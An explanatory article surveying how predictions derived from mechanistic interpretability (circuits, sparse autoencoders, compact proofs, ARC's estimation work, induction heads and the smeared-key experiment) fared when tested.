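# Behavioral predictions derived from mechanistic interpretability and how they fared

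## What it means to predict behavior from a network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal parts. Sometimes an explanation implies a behavior that nobody has looked for yet, and researchers can test for it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. They traced this to components that count characters from the last line break, and saw that in listings of code changes some of these components attend to the characters "@@" instead. This implied that an "@@" in ordinary prose should disrupt the count. When they inserted the characters without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break.

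"Prediction" has two senses here. In machine learning, a language model's output is itself a prediction of the next piece of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the scientific sense, in which a hypothesis commits a researcher to expecting a particular result under stated conditions. The "@@" test is a prediction in the scientific sense because the researchers had a hypothesis about certain components, and that hypothesis could have failed.

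### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before a transformer processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an integer. The model receives a sentence as a list of integers, such as 3, 42, 18, 56, rather than as letters. This makes line breaking hard for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the integers don't indicate how long a word is or how wide the page is.

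The model turns each integer into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, that the layers update. A layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Because layers add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything added so far. This makes the model easier to analyze, since each component's contribution is a separate term in the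 sum.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can read, called its attention pattern, and copies a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so given A B C A B, it favors C.

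A layer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what a neuron with a single meaning would look like. It would be strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its value would shift the output toward or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, but Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

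Researchers have turned from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input) that responds to a recognizable property of the input. For example, one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is active when the current line is roughly 35 to 55 characters long, and another when it is roughly 45 to 65.

To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAE's encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary, setting negative values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted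 sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant. Training penalizes the error of the reconstruction and also the total strength of the features, and the penalty on strength pushes most of them to zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, yet on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in images as well as in text. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves as much as a third of it outside the dictionary, and a forecast that rests on features alone is blind to whatever happens there.

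A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular behavior. In the line-breaking circuit, features for the current position and the line width together produce an estimate of the characters remaining in the line. That estimate combines with features for the planned next word to activate features that predict a line break. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior. Circuits are seldom completely faithful, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behavior.

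### Changing the internals

Observing activations reveals only correlations, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value, and see what changes. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the part of the residual stream that holds the character count, Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.

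Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the activation from another run. The effect is the difference in some score, such as the probability of a line break. If that probability is 0.8 in the normal run and 0.3 after the patch, the patched component accounts for the 0.5 difference. Gurnee and colleagues used average activations instead. Where a line was 42 characters long, they swapped in the average activation for other character counts, and this was enough to change the model's line breaking.

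Steering adds or clamps a direction in the activations to change what the model produces. In the best-known example, described in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's answers began to center on the bridge.

### Three kinds of prediction

A mechanism can support an *input prediction*, which is a prediction about how the unaltered model will respond to a new input, as in the "@@" case. Such predictions are most informative on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the data used for training or analysis. Lee and colleagues explain why with an imaginary translation model. In its training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes the Spanish output masculine. The hypotheses "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" fit the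 data equally well, but only the first implies a bias about professions. Telling them apart requires a sentence that breaks the pattern in the data, such as one about a female doctor.

An *intervention prediction* is a claim about what a model will do after someone ablates, patches or steers part of it. For example, if someone deletes the model's internal character count, line breaks should go wrong while the rest of the text stays intact. Interpretability researchers have mostly tested their work this way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, observe that researchers often predict the effects of interventions but rarely predict outputs on unseen inputs.

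A *training prediction* is about what training will produce, or when. An induction head needs an earlier head to pass each token's identity to the next position, so a model needs at least two attention layers to form one. Among small models, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in those with at least two attention layers. In-context learning is a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of its context, without any change to its weights. If induction heads drive this improvement, in-context learning should also depend on the number of layers, and it should get better at the moment in training when the heads form.

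Some successful predictions belong to none of these kinds because they are about the network's internal structure. After Gurnee and colleagues found one attention head that detects the end of a line, they correctly inferred that there had to be others. This supports their account of the mechanism, but doesn't by itself predict what the model will write.

Success at one kind of prediction may not carry over to another, such as from predicting the effects of interventions to predicting responses to new inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal. A researcher could therefore predict the effect of steering perfectly and still misjudge a new request that triggers refusal through another representation.

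An internal pattern can predict a behavior without causing it. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fit both a counting rule (as many closing as opening parentheses) and a nesting rule (every parenthesis properly matched). All the models classified familiar strings almost perfectly but diverged on unfamiliar ones. Certain attention patterns, measured only on familiar strings, predicted which models would follow the nesting rule. Yet ablation showed that some of the heads with those patterns worked against the rule they predicted. The effect of an ablation on familiar strings was also only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar ones, so predictions about interventions may also fail when the inputs change.

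Predictions about what training will lead to are even less directly supported by a network's internals, because a circuit in a finished network is evidence of what one training run produced. In the parentheses experiment, models trained on the same task and scored nearly the same, but the random seed influenced which rule each one learned, so a model from another run may well learn a different rule.

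### Three questions for every case

Lee and colleagues ask that claims in interpretability be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs, yet meets all three standards. For a single published prediction, rather than a method, it is more useful to ask whether the researchers stated it before they knew the result, whether someone could have made it without looking inside the network, and whether the researchers scored it on a fair sample or on examples they had chosen.

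Philosophers have long contrasted prediction with accommodation, which means fitting a theory to facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone would trust the second person about the last flip. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both denied that the timing itself adds support, and Keynes thought that hypotheses proposed in advance look stronger only because they tend to have independent grounds. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) takes a position that suits interpretability better. It argues that accommodation is a weakness when it fails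 to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the data along with the pattern. A researcher who can choose among thousands of heads and millions of features has plenty of room to overfit. On this view, an explanation fitted afterwards can still have value, but an advance prediction, a claim about behavior made before that behavior was observed, leaves less room for overfitting.

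Evidence that a prediction came before its test is often weak. For the "@@" test, the evidence is that the paper presents the observation about code before the test in prose. That order is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a dated forecast.

A prediction can be early and correct even if interpretability wasn't needed to make it. A programmer who knew "@@" as a marker in listings of code changes might have guessed that it would confuse a model, without examining the model's internals. Testing whether interpretability helped requires a baseline predictor, which is a person, model or simple statistic that makes the same forecast without the interpretability result. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's general problems. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that omitting a baseline can mislead. If a tester could have learned the behavior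 just by questioning the model, an internal tool's apparent success may be due to good questioning. The paper calls this the elicitation confounder. It also shows that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information that the tool's readout carries about the model's answer beyond the new input itself, the answers already seen and any explanation the model gives in words. The tool can therefore add at most 10 percentage points if I is 0.02, and nothing if I is zero.

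Selective examples can make a prediction look more accurate than it is, even when its timing and baseline are sound. Templeton and colleagues say they picked the features in their detailed demonstrations for having straightforward interpretations, and they warn that these do not represent the dictionary as a whole. They also claim that the concept is reliably present when each of these features is active and that changing the feature changes behavior accordingly, but either claim can be true without the other. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly, because most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Predicting that the text is about the bridge whenever this feature is active would therefore work very well on the top twenty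 examples but badly on a random sample of the text where it is active.

Results can also mislead when they are selected from many attempts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many experiences of infants, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many pairings, some were likely to appear by chance. The same problem arises when a researcher steers hundreds of features and publishes the five most striking results, because readers who don't know about the other attempts can't work out the success rate.

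## Predictions derived from the weights of small networks

Some networks are small enough that researchers can predict their behavior from the weights, the numbers learned in training, before looking at any output. Researchers can also often check a claim about a small network against every input, which makes it harder to support the claim with only favorable examples.

### Where an attention head looks and what it writes

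Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that have a single attention layer and no MLPs. Such a model is a product of matrices, which they expanded into a sum of paths from input to output. The direct path bypasses the attention heads, so it can only capture which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through one head and splits into two parts.

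The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head looks. It gives a score to every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes. For each token the head could attend to, it gives the amount by which that token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. (A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) If W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U the matrix that turns vectors into logits, the two circuits are

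QK = W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E  and  OV = W_U · W_OV · W_E

where W_QK and W_OV belong to the head. Each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that makes 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read, but researchers can search for the largest ones. Together the tables give *skip-trigrams*, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely.

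A head's contribution to a skip-trigram is the product f₁(A, B) × f₂(A, C), where f₁ is the attention and f₂ is the effect on the output. Neither factor depends on all three tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in" and 0.5 when it is "at". Full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay".

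| Invented numbers | "mind" (4) | "bay" (3) |
|---|---|---|
| "keep … in" (0.6) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| "keep … at" (0.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and it adds more to "keep … at mind" than to the correct "keep … at bay". Changing the numbers wouldn't solve this, because the product of the two wrong boosts always equals the product of the two right boosts (3.6 here). If the right boosts stay at 2.4 and 1.5, at least one wrong boost must be about 1.9 or higher.

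Elhage and colleagues call these errors bugs and report that they often see them in the heads of trained models. They admit that their printed examples are slightly cherry-picked, but they also published unselected lists of the largest entries. They did not measure how much the bugs worsen the model's predictions. The derivation covers only one head, and the whole model may do better. For example, the direct path or other heads could make "bay" less likely after "in". One can infer from the architecture alone that such bugs should exist, but the weights are needed to find out which phrases they affect.

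Skip-trigrams don't fully describe even a single head. Since attention weights add up to 1, a head that attends more to one token attends less to the rest. If another word earlier in the text drew most of the attention, the weight on "keep" might fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and the boost to "mind" from 2.4 to 0.4. The effect of one earlier token can thus depend on another, as Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote. A list of independent skip-trigrams can't capture this dependence, so predictions made from the list alone will be wrong for some texts.

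### Failures that a circuit pointed to

One researcher ran the test that the skip-trigram work lacks, using small attention-only transformers trained on 24-letter strings, each a block of six letters repeated four times. The direct path suppressed whatever letter had just appeared. This helps on random blocks, where a letter seldom follows itself, but it implies that the models should predict poorly on blocks such as AABBCC, which are valid but rare. On strings with doubled letters, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.31 in two of the models, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 on random strings. The researcher reports finding these strings by analyzing the weights.

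The same analysis gave a prediction for out-of-distribution strings, in which a block such as XYZRST is followed by a different one such as ABCDEF. The attention patterns suggested that a two-layer model would continue with the first block again, and that a modified one-layer model would continue with the second. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.73 on the expected continuation and 6.42 on the other. The one-layer model's loss was also lower on the expected continuation, but only slightly (0.73 against 0.99). The two models had similar losses on ordinary strings, so comparing their test scores would have given little indication of this difference.

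In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. Quirke and Barez concluded that, for a typical answer digit, the model combines information from three columns. One head adds the two digits in the answer digit's own column without accounting for carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right sums to ten or more, which produces a carry, or to exactly nine, which would pass a carry along. The third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. They think the MLP then looks up the right digit for each combination, but did not test this.

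Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100 but too few for 445 + 555 = 1000, where the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns that each sum to nine. The algorithm computes the thousands digit from only the thousands, hundreds and tens columns. None of these produces a carry by itself, so it writes 0.

Quirke and Barez say that their analysis predicted this failure and that experiments then confirmed it, but that order is hard to verify. They describe the failure mainly through training loss curves for different types of question, and they give no error rate for long carries. They took the question types from a mathematical account of what any addition algorithm has to do. Someone who knew only that the model writes from left to right might also have suspected that it would fail on long carries.

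*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) later reported an overall error rate for a one-layer model of the same kind, which got 12,621 of a million five-digit questions wrong, or 1.26%. In a random sum, a column produces a carry with probability 0.45 and sums to nine with probability 0.1. The three-column algorithm fails when a carry has to pass through two consecutive columns that sum to nine. In five-digit numbers this sequence can start in three places, so the algorithm should fail on 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of sums. An algorithm that used only one column to the right would fail on about 17%. If the test questions were random, the three-column account fits the observed error rate well.

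The published mechanism predicts which kind of question the model gets wrong and roughly how many errors it makes, but not always the digits it writes. Quirke and colleagues give 555 + 446 as an example of the failure, which the model answered with 0901 instead of 1001. The three-column algorithm also gets this sum wrong, but its answer is 0001. The one-column rule would give 0901.

Attempts to repair the model support the diagnosis. With one layer, training on more long carries sped up learning but did not lower the final loss, and neither did adding attention heads. Using two layers and three heads did lower the loss, and two five-digit models of this shape made no errors in a million questions each. This suggests that the main problem was the circuit's lack of room for long carries rather than a shortage of examples. In the accurate models, Quirke and colleagues found a different algorithm,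 which marks each column as "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain" (for a sum of nine) and resolves the uncertain ones using the columns to their right. All 27 accurate models that could add contained the parts this algorithm requires, but different heads performed the same tasks in different models. A forecast about carries may therefore transfer to a newly trained model even if a forecast about a particular head does not.

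### Two explanations of the same network

In the addition work, one team revised its own account. For networks that combine permutations, two teams studied the same architecture and task and reached different conclusions. A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that results from applying one after the other. The permutations form what mathematicians call a *group*, in which combining two permutations counts as multiplication.

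Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. It is possible to assign each permutation a a matrix ρ(a) in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network turns its inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer c a logit based on

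trace of ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

If this explanation is right, the logits should be sums of such traces, which anyone can check without looking at the weights. In the main network, Chughtai and colleagues found that traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss on test questions by 70%. They also reported finding the matrices in the weights and their products in the activations.

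In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) could not find the matrix multiplication except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They proposed that the network sorts permutations into *cosets*. In the simplest examples, a coset contains all the permutations that put a certain object in a certain position, such as object 4 in first place. Each neuron adds a number for the left permutation to a number for the right one, and the sum is zero exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset. Twenty-five facts of the form "object i is in position j" are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

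If the coset account is right, replacing the network's activation function, ReLU, with the absolute value should improve a trained network, although such a change would normally be expected to do damage. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative sum (not in the coset) becomes indistinguishable from a sum of zero (in the coset), and the network needs extra neurons to make up for the lost information. The absolute value keeps all nonzero sums distinct from zero. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, average accuracy reached 100% and average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text mentions only a halving.) They also reversed the sign of the numbers for one permutation, which should stop the sums from canceling, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they reversed both signs, which should preserve the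 canceling, accuracy stayed at 100%.

These results favor cosets over matrix multiplication, because the matrix account gives no reason to expect the absolute value to help. Chughtai and colleagues' prediction about the output was correct and fairly precise, but the 84.8% figure can't distinguish between the two mechanisms. Stander and colleagues proved that a network that counts shared cosets will also produce logits that correlate with the traces.

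In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both groups missed part of the structure. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors, which the matrices from the first account permute. For permutations of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five objects, five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron measures the vectors along a single direction, so the number it assigns to a permutation can take only a few values. This would explain why Stander and colleagues saw neurons that divide permutations into a few classes.

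### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A unified explanation could be plausible and still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method turns an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. Without an explanation, the program can run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of compute. A good explanation should let the program skip most of that work and still return a high bound. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out, this tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it.

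Gross and colleagues applied the method to one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. They examined one model in detail and found that its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. So given 40, 39, 39 and 39, the head gives the 40 a little more attention than the three 39s combined.

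They then computed accuracy bounds for 151 models trained from different random seeds. Running every input took about 140 trillion operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used only part of the explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3%. A proof that used the whole explanation needed about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

The 70.2% is a guaranteed minimum, so the models may fail on fewer than three inputs in ten. The program assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a loose bound shows that something remains unaccounted for, but not what it is. The explanation may fit the network poorly, or the proof may use a good explanation badly. In one comparison, with the same explanation and about the same amount of computation, a better way of bounding a sum of two terms raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.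 Among proofs of similar length, bounds also tended to be tighter for models whose weights matched the explanation more closely.

Small errors are the main obstacle. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simplified version, every error was small, but the program had to allow for the case where the errors all reinforced each other. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

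Wu and colleagues guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the permutation networks they trained, about three times faster than by checking every input. They could not get a useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their account is more complete, though the accuracy it guaranteed was below 95% for more than half of the networks.

In both studies, the networks have so few possible inputs (14,400 pairs for permutations of five objects) that the researchers could also compute the exact accuracy. The guarantees therefore measured the quality of the explanations but revealed no new behavior, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs gave no qualitatively new insights.

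### Estimates that compete with sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their project, has made such estimates its main goal. Its baseline is random sampling, running a network on random inputs and averaging the results, which requires no understanding of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that the organization set out to beat this baseline in 2025. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this effort, the *matching sampling principle*, which holds that some algorithm that exploits the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

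The main success so far concerns MLPs with random weights. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), estimates computed from the weights significantly outperformed sampling when the networks were wide (had many neurons per layer). The algorithm starts with the distribution of possible inputs and works out an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer, without running the network on any particular input. It describes these distributions by their cumulants (the mean, the variance and their higher-order counterparts). ARC introduced the basic algorithm in 2022, but says it found the details that made the estimates accurate by trying to beat sampling.

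Such estimates could help most with rare outputs. If a network produces some output once in a billion inputs, a million random samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimated rate will be zero. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods with access to the weights beat simple sampling at this kind of task. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a much more ambitious plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

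The networks in the 2026 result are untrained, so they have no learned behavior to predict. The contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched with the company AIcrowd to improve ARC's algorithms also uses random MLPs. Trained networks are harder because their weights depend on each other in ways that random weights don't, and ARC treats extending the algorithms to them as a further step.

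## Training experiments: induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

The best-known predictions about training concern induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. If so, a change to the architecture that makes the heads easier to form should also make in-context learning improve earlier in training.

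### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. Where an attention head looks depends on a comparison between a query, which is a vector computed at the current position, and a key, which is a vector computed at each position the head can read. Induction takes two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes "preceded by A" into B's residual stream.
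2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches positions that come right after an A. It matches the key at B, because that key now includes what the previous-token head wrote.
3. The induction head copies B from that position and raises B's logit, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A skip-trigram, by contrast, covers only particular tokens.

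In a one-layer model, the key at B contains nothing about the token before it, so a query from the second A can't pick B out. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A start with no shared information. Adding a previous-token head to the same layer wouldn't help, because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can't do the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can.

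Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different method in OpenAI's GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position, and a later head attends to the next position. This method also needs two layers.

### Scoring the heads and the learning

Reading the weights is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass the test by having learned which tokens usually go together.

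The *prefix-matching score* measures where a head attends. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for n random tokens that appear twice in a row:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n

Here α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. The current token last appeared at position i − n, so i − n + 1 is the position right after it. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1.

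The *in-context learning score* is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative if the extra 450 tokens of context help the model predict. Olsson and colleagues mostly discuss its size, measured in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

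This is a broad measure, since anything in the earlier text that helps the model predict the later text counts. It doesn't isolate few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. Most of these had 200 training snapshots each. Six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had only 14 or 15 each.

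In the models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was less than 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats afterwards, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The overall loss, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a bump in the curve. The researchers call this period the *phase change* and place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main account, but at 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models' training. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

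According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah discovered the bump in a two-layer model, had the idea of checking which tokens' losses had changed most, and then connected the bump to in-context learning. The researchers therefore developed their explanation for that model after seeing the bump.

Finding the same coincidence in other models is a better test, but those models were not very independent, because all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, though small models trained only on books also went through the phase change. The missing jump in one-layer models also fits the explanation, but Jared Kaplan and colleagues had already found that one-layer transformers don't follow the same scaling laws as deeper ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) later reported the same coincidence in a small transformer trained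 on a synthetic labeling task.

Changes in how well models predict individual tokens also fit the algorithm. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the phase change made a model much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. It made the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Someone who knew the algorithm could have predicted this error, but Olsson and colleagues present it as an observation and call the example anecdotal.

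The timing of the phase change depends on how researchers train the model. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the length of each sequence in tokens). They found that induction heads start to form after about

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. This may explain why the models in the 2022 study changed at about the same time despite a thousandfold range in size. They all had a context size of 8,192 and, early in training, about a million tokens per update.

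With those models' settings, however, the equation predicts that the heads form after a little under 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion observed in the small models. The gap might be due to differences in training, since the small models used a longer context than any Aoyama and colleagues used to train their own, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. The equation also estimates only when the heads form, not whether they cause the improvement in in-context learning.

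### The smeared-key experiment

To test for a cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't form an induction head because the key at B contains nothing about A. The researchers removed this obstacle by letting each key mix in the key of the previous token, a design they call *smeared keys*:

new key at position j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. If s is 1, the head works as usual. If s is 0, the key at B is A's key, so if the query from the second A matches A's key, the head attends to B. Smearing doesn't change what the head copies from a position, so the head still copies B. Smearing therefore replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

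If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change. The researchers wrote that the change might come earlier in deeper models with smeared keys. This makes sense because these models no longer have to learn a previous-token head first. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, the researchers expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time.

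The results matched the main hypothesis. The one-layer model with smeared keys had the jump in in-context learning, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. In the two-layer model with smeared keys, the jump came earlier than in the ordinary two-layer model. The paper extends this result to "two-layer and larger models", but presents smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

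This experiment weakens one rival explanation, that the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine its layers, which could make many abilities possible besides induction. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, yet with smeared keys it still had the jump. So combining layers can't be necessary for the jump in general, though the rival explanation could hold for deeper models.

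However, smeared keys may also let a head do things other than induction, such as respond to particular pairs of neighboring tokens, like "New York", earlier in the text. The main reason to credit induction is that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, in both the modified and the ordinary models.

The paper reports the prediction and the result together, so it contains no dated record that the prediction came first. The prediction about one-layer models was very likely made in advance, though, because there is little reason to build a one-layer model with smeared keys unless one already suspects that missing information about the previous token holds such models back. That prediction could also have failed. The prediction about deeper models was less risky, because the claim that a change "might" come earlier is compatible with any result.

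Someone who knew nothing about induction heads might also have expected smeared keys to help. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, note that networks for images, video, speech and text have long combined information from neighboring positions. Knowing this, a person might have expected a somewhat lower loss, but not a sudden jump in in-context learning in a model that otherwise never has one.

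Xu and colleagues also ran their own test of a very similar change, which mixes in the previous token's values (the information a head copies) as well as its keys. They trained models on random sequences in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. An ordinary one-layer model struggled, but a one-layer model with the change learned the task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. The benefit was specific to induction, since the change made no clear difference when the task was to memorize which token follows a given pair.

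Xu and colleagues then used the change in large language models. After 500 billion training tokens, a 2.9-billion-parameter model with the change averaged 38.57 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.45 for an ordinary model of the same size. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.83 with the change and 38.06 without it. They take these gains as a sign that induction matters for language modeling, but their own measurements make this uncertain. A one-layer induction head needs the previous token's key and the current token's value, and only 17 of 128 sets of keys and values in the 2.9-billion-parameter model tended toward that combination. The change also made training more stable at high learning rates, which may account for part of the gain.

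### Removing heads from small models

Besides testing smeared keys, which change what a model can learn, Olsson and colleagues tested what a trained model relies on. They removed attention heads from the small models one at a time and recalculated the in-context learning score. They repeated this at snapshots throughout training, for more than 50,000 ablations in all.

Each ablation used two runs of the model. The first was a normal run that recorded where every head attended. The second set one head's output to zero and held all the attention patterns fixed. Removing a previous-token head in this way doesn't change where the induction head attends, so the method can miss much of what the previous-token head contributes to induction.

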